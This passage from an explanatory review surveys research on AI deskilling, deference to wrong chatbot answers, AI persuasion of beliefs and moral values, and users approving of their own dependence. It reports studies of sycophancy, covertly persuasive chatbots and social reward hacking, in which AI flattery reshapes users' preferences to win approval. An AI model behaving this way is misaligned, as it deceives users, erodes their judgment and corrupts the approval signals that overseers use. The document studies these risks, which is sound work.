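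Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, do not settle whether relying on AI weakens people's skills. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled ten studies of programming students and found an average gain of 0.14 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47. The results depended heavily on whether students still had AI during the test. A better-known analysis of 69 studies reported a gain of 0.7, but *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) argues that it measured academic performance, which can improve without lasting learning. Fan adds that an analysis of mathematics teaching found a gain of 0.42 but also signs of substantial publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and omit null ones.

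Fan concludes that AI can raise or lower people's unaided ability, apparently depending on how much of the thinking they do themselves, and that nobody yet knows which effect prevails across a whole population. The experiments that measure learning are small, and the records of millions of chatbot conversations show what people asked for but not what they could later do alone.

### Doctors who already had the skill

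Most of these studies concern learners. The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced an AI to highlight suspicious growths. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of colonoscopies on days without the AI.

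A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to the AI, and Poland suspended its screening program at the same time, in January 2022. The centers therefore took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even on the days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it was introduced. Either a change in patients or doctors becoming less attentive would explain both declines. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

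A Norwegian trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 29.7% of colonoscopies before they had AI and 30.0% after its removal. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect might be temporary, since those doctors were still using AI on other days. Doctors may also have become worse only at spotting very small growths, which the Norwegian measure did not count. Some of the less experienced doctors in the trial also did too few procedures to rule out a modest loss of skill.

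In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one center for three years and found no decline in performance on procedures done without AI. But the experience doctors gained over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. A single study is a good reason to run better trials, but a poor basis for claiming that AI makes doctors worse.

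### Accepting wrong answers

A person can keep a skill but not use it, as when she adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for herself. Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They ran three experiments using questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example of such a question, a patch of lilies doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and people are asked how long it took to cover half the lake. Many say 24 days, but the answer is 47.

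In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a confident explanation either way. People consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

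People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Overall, they were about 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale than people working alone, although roughly half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The 80% figure overstates how much people deferred to the chatbot, because many would have given the same wrong answer without it. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. In the third experiment, people who earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people without the payment or feedback. So at least some people in the second group could have caught the errors but did not bother. The experiments measured deference only while the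 AI was present, so they cannot show whether people reasoned worse afterward.

### Is a lost skill harmless if the tool stays?

Someone could accept this evidence and still see no problem. A driver who relies on satellite navigation may forget how to read a map but will rarely need to. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice. If AI remains available and is usually right, people could spend the time they save on something they enjoy more.

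Liu and colleagues answer that some skills are foundations for others. A child who leaves fractions to a calculator and never understands them will struggle with algebra. This is a good argument about children and other learners, but it gives a retired engineer less reason to keep practicing fractions.

The comparison with navigation also assumes that the tool keeps working as it did. An outage can make an assistant unavailable for an afternoon, and its developer can change its behavior overnight, as OpenAI did when it updated GPT-4o. For many tasks this would only be a nuisance, but it is more serious for a doctor or pilot who must take over at short notice.

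Two other features make satellite navigation unusually safe to rely on. The driver chooses the destination, and she usually finds out if the route is bad because she ends up late or in the wrong place. Ruth has no such check on her assistant's letters. If they are dull, her brother may be too polite to tell her, and she may assume his replies are shorter because he is busy. As agents begin to decide when to write and what to say, she also loses some of the control that the driver has in choosing the destination.

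### The skills that alignment depends on

For alignment, the most important skills for people to keep are those they use to notice when an AI is serving them badly, since their corrections depend on these skills. Alignment doesn't require them to keep every skill. If Ruth forgets how to spell "necessary", her assistant can still serve her well.

She needs to notice what is happening in her own life. If the assistant summarizes her brother's letters and she stops reading them, she may miss that he has begun to sound lonely, and then her requests will not reflect it. The colonoscopy studies come closest to testing this kind of skill because they measure whether doctors notice what is in front of them, but their results conflict.

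She also needs to judge an answer. A rough calculation from Shaw and Nave's first experiment shows how little approval can reveal about quality when people judge carelessly. Suppose that half of an assistant's answers are right, and that following an answer counts as approving it. If people approve 93% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, then the chance that an approved answer is right is

0.93 / (0.93 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

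Knowing that someone approved an answer raises the chance that it is right only from 50% to 54%. With the acceptance rates of people who received payment and feedback, the chance rises to about 62%. These numbers do not describe actual training data, because real assistants are right far more often on questions this easy and the researchers chose questions designed to mislead. But they show how a developer could collect thousands of approvals and learn little about which answers are right.

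Debugging is one such skill, so Shen and Tamkin worry that programmers who learn with AI will be less able to supervise it. Other people and automated tests can make up for some of the loss. An experienced engineer can review a junior's code, a program can test it, and a second doctor at a hospital can check the same images. This works as long as some people still learn the skill and the reviewers haven't become equally inclined to accept whatever the AI produces.

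Nobody else can work out what Ruth cares about for her in the same way. She may sit down to write about the weather and find, halfway through, that she really wants to apologize for missing her brother's wedding. If an assistant always turns her notes into a finished letter, she may never realize this, and she will approve the letter about the weather because nothing seems to be missing. Tests of fractions, programming and polyp detection cannot measure that loss.

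## Do conversations with AI change what people believe and value?

Ruth's assistant wrote her letters, and its suggestions also led her to think that busy people do not read long ones. Researchers have tested tens of thousands of people and found that AI can change their minds, at least for a while and at least when someone has set it up to do so.

The implications for alignment depend on whether a conversation has changed a person's factual beliefs or their moral values. Someone can check whether a new factual belief is true, but a new moral value changes the goals the assistant should serve. Opinions on public issues, such as whether to cap rents, mix factual beliefs with values, so a new opinion doesn't show whether the person has learned something or has come to care about something else.

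### Beliefs about facts

Some of the changes are clear improvements. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave each of them evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. These figures are approximate because the study's data page, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, gained correction data in September 2026 and now lists 2,044 people in the main analyses. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that such conversations reduce belief even when people think they are talking to a human, so the effect doesn't depend on special trust in machines.

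AI can also correct more ordinary mistakes. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on a question such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Among those who had not been warned about the AI, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4 after three rounds of conversation with GPT-4.1. The researchers chose people who already held the misconception and had no control group that skipped the conversation, so some of that drop might have happened anyway.

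*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that leading models also increased belief in conspiracy theories when researchers instructed them to mislead. Participants who then received an immediate correction typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Conversations that debunked a theory were also more likely than those that promoted one to change someone's belief by a very large amount. These results are reassuring if people hear from both sides, but less so for someone who gets most of her information from one assistant and never sees the correction.

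### Opinions on political issues

The largest persuasion study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. The models tried to persuade people toward a given side of one of 707 issues. On average, a conversation moved opinion 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later.

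The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than telling it to tell stories or appeal to moral values, but it also made the model less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A person persuaded this way may have based her new opinion on several true claims and a few false ones.

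Personal details about the user added less than one point to the effect. But the models had only a person's starting opinion and a few facts such as age and party, so this result may not apply to an assistant that remembers years of conversations.

The researchers also built a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change a person's opinion, rather than how much the person would like it. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the reward model chose one. For open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, went from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. So a developer could cheaply select for replies that change people's opinions. The experiment doesn't show that training on ordinary approval would have the same result.

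Conversations with AI can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. The AI instructions that changed attitudes most produced the fewest signatures, though still far more than in the control group. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among those who already had.

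Any system that learns what people want from what they do can mistake an AI's influence on their behavior for a change in their preferences. Someone who already opposed nuclear weapons may sign a petition against them because an AI asked her at a convenient moment. Her signature would reflect the AI's request as well as her opinion, so it would not by itself show that her opposition had grown.

### Suggestions that arrive while someone is writing

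Ruth's case is closer to experiments on writing assistants, because she never asks her assistant to debate anything. Early work suggested that a biased assistant could affect movie and restaurant reviews. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether such an assistant could also change opinions on a public issue. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

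People whose assistant favored social media wrote sentences that were about twice as likely as the control group's to argue in its favor. In a survey afterward, 45% of these people said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect on survey answers was 0.22 standard deviations for the favorable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. These are small effects from a task that took about six minutes, and the researchers did not check whether they lasted.

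Few participants noticed the slant. Even when the assistant contradicted their own view, more than half said its suggestions were balanced and reasonable. Only about 14% suspected that the study was about the assistant's effect on opinions, so a wish to please the researchers probably does not explain the result.

To study how AI suggestions influence writers, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, showed 19 writers replays of their own sessions with an opinionated assistant and asked what they had been thinking. They also analyzed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often arrived before writers had worked out their own ideas. The writers then judged whether they agreed with a suggestion and built on it, instead of searching their memories for something to say. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text. Topics raised in suggestions were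 more likely to appear in the essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly.

A later study from Cornell University tested more divisive issues, including the death penalty. Attitudes moved toward the AI's position even among people who used none of its text, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale and that the suggestions had more effect than the same arguments in a static list. Merely reading the arguments therefore can't explain the whole shift.

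### Do warnings help?

The Cornell researchers warned some people that the AI would be biased and told others afterward that it had been. Neither reduced the effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison had more success when they told some participants before the conversation that ChatGPT's training data favored the political party they opposed, and showed them a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. This pointed warning reduced the change in belief by 28%, and people who received it wrote and argued more. A vaguer notice, that models have biases which AI labs try to correct, was less effective.

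Together these results suggest that people resist an AI's persuasion when they think it is working against their side, but not when they are told only that it may be slanted. Even when people resisted, most of the persuasive effect remained. The warning that worked also did some harm, because the AI in that experiment was correcting mistakes and the warning made people less receptive to the corrections. Warning people to distrust everything an assistant tells them will protect some of them from bad arguments, but it will also lead others to reject good ones.

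### Moral judgments after a five-minute conversation

People may easily change their opinions about social media or tax cuts because they do not care much about these topics. Psychologists generally expect moral judgments to be more stable. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* with 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong.

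Each person judged eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. For each one, they rated from 1 to 9 how immoral the act was and how much punishment it deserved, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the act again. In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the immorality rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. Its instructions were to influence people subtly, through questions and comparisons, and never to reveal which way it was pushing. In the four control rounds, a chatbot made small talk about topics such as cats and dogs.

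Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all the scenarios again. The table shows their average immorality ratings. Only 26 of them had given first ratings low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness.

| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgment | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgment | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk (control) | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

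Teng and colleagues report effects of 0.74 to 1.58 standard deviations just after the conversations and 1.04 to more than 2 at the follow-up. They describe the effect as growing stronger, but the last two sets of ratings did not differ significantly. Punishment ratings showed smaller and less consistent changes.

The design makes the lasting effect hard to judge. Each person's first rating determined which way the chatbot pushed them, and this was nearly always toward the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle anyway when people answer a second time. The control group's average doesn't show this shift because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel out.

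Teng and colleagues checked for the problem by splitting the control ratings into high and low. Neither group changed over the five minutes of conversation, so the immediate shift is probably real. But the high control ratings fell significantly over the next two weeks without any persuasion, so some of the leniency at the follow-up would have appeared anyway. Choosing the direction at random for every scenario would have avoided this.

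Small talk is also a weak control, because spending five minutes thinking about why a manager might promote a relative could moderate someone's judgment whatever the chatbot's aim. A control group that discussed the same scenario with a neutral chatbot would have shown how much the slant added.

The paper's claim that participants were unaware of the influence has little support. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they noticed it. They inferred that participants hadn't because they rated the two chatbots as about equally likable and convincing, but people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it.

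### Models with a fixed moral outlook

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They gave one version of GPT-4o deontological principles, which base the morality of an action on rules such as not harming people, and another version utilitarian principles, which base it on the action's consequences for overall well-being.

To measure people's own inclinations, the researchers used a method from the psychologists Conway and Gawronski called process dissociation. It relies on 20 dilemmas about harmful actions. In ten of them, the harm brings about a greater good, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten, a similar harm achieves too little to be worth it, so both principles reject it. Let I be the share of conflicting dilemmas in which a person rejects the harm, and C the share in which she rejects it when the principles agree.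 Her utilitarian inclination U and deontological inclination D are then

U = C − I

D = I / (1 − U)

U measures how much the consequences change a person's answers. D measures how often she rejects harm when the consequences don't determine her answer. Someone who rejects 9 of the 10 harms that achieve little and 4 of the 10 that do more good has U = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and D = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Measuring them separately allows a person to score high on both, whereas a simple count of her answers to the conflicting dilemmas would treat more of one as less of the other.

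Study 1 followed 124 people over three waves. They first answered the dilemmas alone. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two models, and the person discussed each dilemma with it before answering. Two weeks after that, everyone answered alone again. The table gives average scores on a standardized scale, where zero is close to the overall average.

| Model | Inclination | Before | With the model | Two weeks later |
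|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each model raised the inclination that matched its principles and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Study 1 had no group without a model, so it can't show how scores would have changed without one. But random assignment makes the differences between the groups good evidence of the models' effect, and better evidence than Teng and colleagues' design can provide.

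Study 2 added a control group that answered the dilemmas without AI. Among 274 Americans, the deontological model raised deontological inclination by 0.77 standard deviations over the control group and lowered utilitarian inclination by 0.75. The utilitarian model raised utilitarian inclination by 0.67. This study had no follow-up.

### Does a different answer show a different value?

Teng and colleagues asked participants only about scenarios they had discussed, so the results show that judgments about particular acts changed, but not whether the principles behind them did. Lyu and colleagues combined answers to 20 dilemmas, which comes closer to measuring a principle. But participants had discussed all 20 with the model, and two weeks later some may simply have remembered what they had decided.

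Study 2 provides some better evidence of changed values because it included issues that nobody had discussed. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies, including compulsory vaccination, legal euthanasia and the death penalty. Lyu and colleagues estimated that the deontological model, by raising deontological inclination, reduced people's willingness to vote for each of the 11. They suggest that people who worry about breaking moral rules prefer to leave existing policies alone. The utilitarian model had no such effect on any policy. These estimates cover only the part of the model's effect that passes through deontological inclination, and they assume that this inclination caused the policy views. They do not establish that people who talked with the model opposed the policies more than the control group did.

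Dilemmas also have a weakness that Lyu and colleagues acknowledge. They ask people to accept that a harmful act will certainly produce the stated result and that nothing else could. A person may refuse to sacrifice one life because she doubts that doing so would save five. If a model convinced her that it would, her utilitarian score would rise even though her values had stayed the same. The researchers answer that earlier work has linked judgments about dilemmas to real decisions, but they did not test real decisions themselves.

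The moral experiments therefore show that AI can change people's answers to moral questions for at least two weeks, but they are weaker evidence that AI changes the principles behind those answers.

### From instructed models to everyday assistants

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers told the AI which position to take, and often told it to persuade. Most people's assistants have no such instructions and may be more inclined to agree with their users. Jakesch and colleagues found that when participants argued strongly against GPT-3's assigned position, its suggestions began to agree with them, so the researchers had to keep inserting hidden reminders to make it hold that position. Without the reminders, the assistant might have reinforced people's existing opinions instead of changing them.

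The models in Lyu and colleagues' experiments are closer to a commercial assistant, because they argued from consistent principles and not to win support for particular policies. Their results would apply best to an assistant that regularly reasons from one moral outlook. An assistant that sets out several views, or adopts the user's, might have little effect or a different effect.

An AI's answer can influence people even when it comes with no argument. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw only a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer 32.7% of the time. However, judging faces is very different from judging right and wrong.

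The closest evidence on ordinary writing help comes from *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), in which 2,939 people wrote about political issues with and without AI, and other people judged the writers from the text. The writers seemed more opinionated when they used AI. They objected to many of the distortions but preferred the AI's version even when they knew about them. When the researchers trained reward models to reduce the distortions, people accepted the text less often. People's approval can therefore favor text that misrepresents them. The study measured how the writers came across, not whether their own opinions changed. Their opinions could change too, since people sometimes infer what they think from what they have said, as Jakesch and colleagues point out.

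Participants in these studies were also paid for their attention, and both of Hackenburg's teams doubt that many people would choose to spend several minutes discussing politics with an AI. This objection applies less to assistants that people already use every day, because an influential remark can appear during a task they care about.

Years of reliance are harder still to predict. The longest follow-up in these experiments was two months, and none of them tracked people through repeated conversations. A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a monthly conversation moves someone's opinion by 10 points, and 4 of those points remain a month later, about the proportion that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found. If what remains keeps shrinking at the same rate, the total shift levels off at

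10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points.

If the 4 points are permanent, she will have moved 54 points just after the twelfth conversation. Both patterns fit a single measurement after one month. Real people would also hear from friends, reach the end of the scale, or learn to discount an assistant that keeps making the same point.

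## Do people come to want, and approve of, their own dependence?

If Ruth came to resent how much she needed her assistant, she would rate it lower or stop using it, and its developer would have a reason to change it. But if she came to like needing it, she would rate it higher. Her ratings would then reward her dependence when they should signal a problem, and they would do nothing to slow the cycle in which dependence and approval increase each other.

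Ratings could go wrong in this way because people approve of an assistant that takes over their judgment, or because relying on it makes them want more of it. Several studies provide evidence about approval, but the evidence that reliance increases demand comes mainly from one four-week trial.

### A relationship that changes the judge

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) explain why users' approval might not be a reliable way to detect problems. A long relationship with an AI can change what a person wants and how she perceives what she gets. She may grow fond of her assistant, feel indebted to it or wish to please it, and so judge its work more kindly. They expect this problem to grow as assistants remember more about people and do more for them, because people will find such assistants harder to replace. They call for research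 on "socioaffective alignment", aligning AI with human goals while accounting for how an AI and its user's social and emotional life influence each other.

A system is reward hacking when it scores well in a way its designers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more to clean up. Kirk and colleagues describe a social version, in which an AI's flattery or apparent affection changes users' preferences and perceptions. This gets the AI longer conversations or better ratings while harming their long-term well-being.

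Kirk and colleagues use Basic Psychological Needs Theory to describe what a contented user might be losing. The theory ties well-being to competence (the experience of mastering something), autonomy (making choices that are one's own) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Ruth's assistant could please her every month while she loses practice at writing, adopts its idea of a good letter and drifts away from her brother. The theory therefore offers a standard that doesn't depend on her approval, but the standard is hard to apply. Kirk and colleagues leave open how far an assistant should challenge what a person wants now for the sake of her growth, how she can make her own choices while the relationship reshapes her preferences, and how much AI companionship is compatible with her need for other people.

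### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such losses in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so this is partly a company's study of its own product. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. They searched for three kinds of risk:

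- Reality distortion potential, where the AI could lead someone to a false belief, for example by confirming that her neighbors are spying on her.
- Value judgment distortion potential, where someone hands moral judgments to the AI, for example by asking it whether she is a good person.
- Action distortion potential, where someone hands over actions or decisions that express her values, such as what to write to a partner after a fight.

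The researchers say "potential" because they could seldom tell from a transcript whether a message went against the person's values. They compare relying on AI to visiting a doctor. A doctor controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness, which creates a potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor uses that position as the patient would wish. Likewise, Ruth's letters could count as action distortion potential even if each one expressed exactly what she meant.

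AI models analyzed the 1.5 million conversations, and no person read them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 on each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers checked the larger model against 350 ratings that a person had given to 50 conversations from users who had submitted feedback. The model's ratings matched the person's 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. A separate check found that the small model had discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger one would have rated moderate or severe for some kind of distortion potential.

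Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health and wellness, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

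The 0.076% figure for severe cases is less precise than it looks. Sharma and colleagues deliberately included many severe cases among the 50 conversations they checked, so the check gives little evidence of how often the procedure flags an ordinary conversation by mistake. One such mistake in every 2,000 conversations would account for 0.05 of the 0.076%. They also warn against treating their rates as precise. The difference between personal and technical conversations is more trustworthy because it is large.

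They also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%, but no actual distortion of value judgments.

That last result is weak evidence that people's values are safe. A user would usually be counted only if she noticed that a judgment was not really hers and said so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed along with her judgment would see nothing to complain about, so the method is most likely to miss the kind of change that matters most for alignment.

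### What users approve of and what they regret

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. This was also true across different subjects, so it does not simply reflect kinder ratings from people who talk about their relationships.

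Some of this approval follows from how the researchers defined the categories. Their instructions for rating reality distortion treat a user's objections as a sign that the problem is milder, and reserve the severe level for users who rarely or never push back. Someone who argued with Claude was therefore less likely to be placed in the worrying group, and probably also less likely to give a thumbs-up. We also don't know how the same users would have rated an answer that left more of the judgment to them. The ratings are consistent with people liking to hand over their judgment, but don't show that this is why they approved.

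Approval can miss harm that users regret only later, or not at all. Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners, relatives or people they were dating, then came back upset, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with signs of actual action distortion had lower ratings than average, so ratings do reflect regret that users feel before they rate. But users who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them, and their conversations had higher ratings than average.

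Regret is also too rare, and often too late, to affect a developer's overall figures. At a rate of 0.018%, about 270 of 1.5 million conversations would involve actual action distortion. If every one of those users had changed a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, the overall approval rate would have fallen by less than 0.02 percentage points. Ruth also taps thumbs-up on a letter before her brother has read it, so her rating can't reflect how he reacts.

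### Does training pass the preference on?

Developers seldom train on raw ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, also called a reward model. They had Claude models write 360 prompts likely to draw out answers that take over the user's judgment, and collected 32 answers to each. They used the preference model to pick the best answer from larger and larger groups. If the model favored answers that take over the user's judgment, it would pick them more often as the groups grew.

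The share of answers in which the assistant took over neither rose nor fell much. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may have removed any leaning in users' ratings. But the model also did little to discourage these answers, so training with it would leave the assistant about as likely to take over as before. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the answers sometimes classified similar ones differently. Still, this result counts against the simplest version of the worry, that every round of training makes an assistant more controlling. The earlier experiments on training with simulated feedback found a stronger effect, but they rewarded the model directly for users' approval.

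The problem also appears to have grown over the year. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The sharpest rise came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the increase took place over several months, and a new model would more likely cause a sudden jump. Personal subjects also became more common, but this doesn't fully explain the increase, because the rate rose within those subjects too.

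People may have become more willing to confide in an AI, which would fit the loop. Or, as models improved, fewer people may have bothered to send a thumbs-down about broken code, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the remaining feedback. Sharma and colleagues do not choose between these explanations, and the ratings alone can't show which is right.

### Flattering advice

Experiments can show more directly whether people prefer answers that serve them badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often, on average, than people answering the same sorts of questions. The models also took the writer's side about half the time when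 given 2,000 stories from an online forum where members had judged each writer to be in the wrong.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute in which the forum had judged them at fault, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot set up to do one or the other.

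In all three, people who got the flattering advice felt more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. In the real conflicts, they rated themselves about 25% more in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Telling people that the advice came from an AI instead of a human did not significantly change their judgments about the dispute.

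An earlier version of the research, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), suggests a reason for the effect on apologies. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. If Ruth asked such an assistant whether she had been wrong to miss her brother's wedding, it might reassure her without raising how he felt. She might not notice the omission, and would probably think the advice was good.

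Because participants were randomly assigned their advice, these experiments are better evidence about approval than the Claude ratings. They leave some doubt about whether the advice did harm in the real conflicts, because nobody knew who had been at fault, and a person who owes no apology loses little by not making one. The imagined disputes avoid that problem but are less realistic. Despite the word "dependence" in the title, Cheng and colleagues measured people's willingness to come back after a single conversation, which doesn't show whether they would function badly without the AI.

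### Wanting more while liking it less

Testing whether repeated use creates its own demand requires longer studies. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship by using a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity as it produced its answers. Adding the vector made the model warmer, more personal, and more likely to simulate emotion and claim experiences of its own, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five vector strengths and to conversations about either emotional topics or British politics.

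The trial borrows a distinction from research on addiction between liking, the pleasure a person gets from something, and wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes she no longer enjoys. To measure liking, the researchers asked people after each conversation to rate how likeable and engaging the AI had been, on a scale from 0 to 100. To measure wanting, they asked people at the end of each week how much they agreed, on the same scale, that they felt sad the week's conversations were over.

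In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But sadness rose over the month in every group, and it rose faster among people with the relationship-seeking versions, who averaged 6 points higher than people with the distant ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access.

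The researchers also sorted individuals by whether each measure rose or fell for them over the month:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% of people who wanted the AI more while liking it less are a worry because the researchers regard that pattern as a sign that dependence is forming. But the figure covers everyone in the trial, including people who talked with a cold and formal AI, so it does not measure the effect of relationship-seeking. To estimate that effect, the researchers compared the warm versions with the distant ones and found about one extra case for every 23 people exposed, an increase of about 4 percentage points. The estimate was one extra case for every 11 when they compared people who had a warm AI and emotional topics with people who had a distant AI and political topics.

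These are early signs of dependence at most. The researchers sorted people only by the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell very slightly counted the same as someone who had grown tired of the AI. Sadness at the end of a pleasant routine is a mild form of distress, and the researchers did not test whether anyone coped worse without the AI. The evidence for one extra case in 23 is only moderately strong (one-sided p = 0.025).

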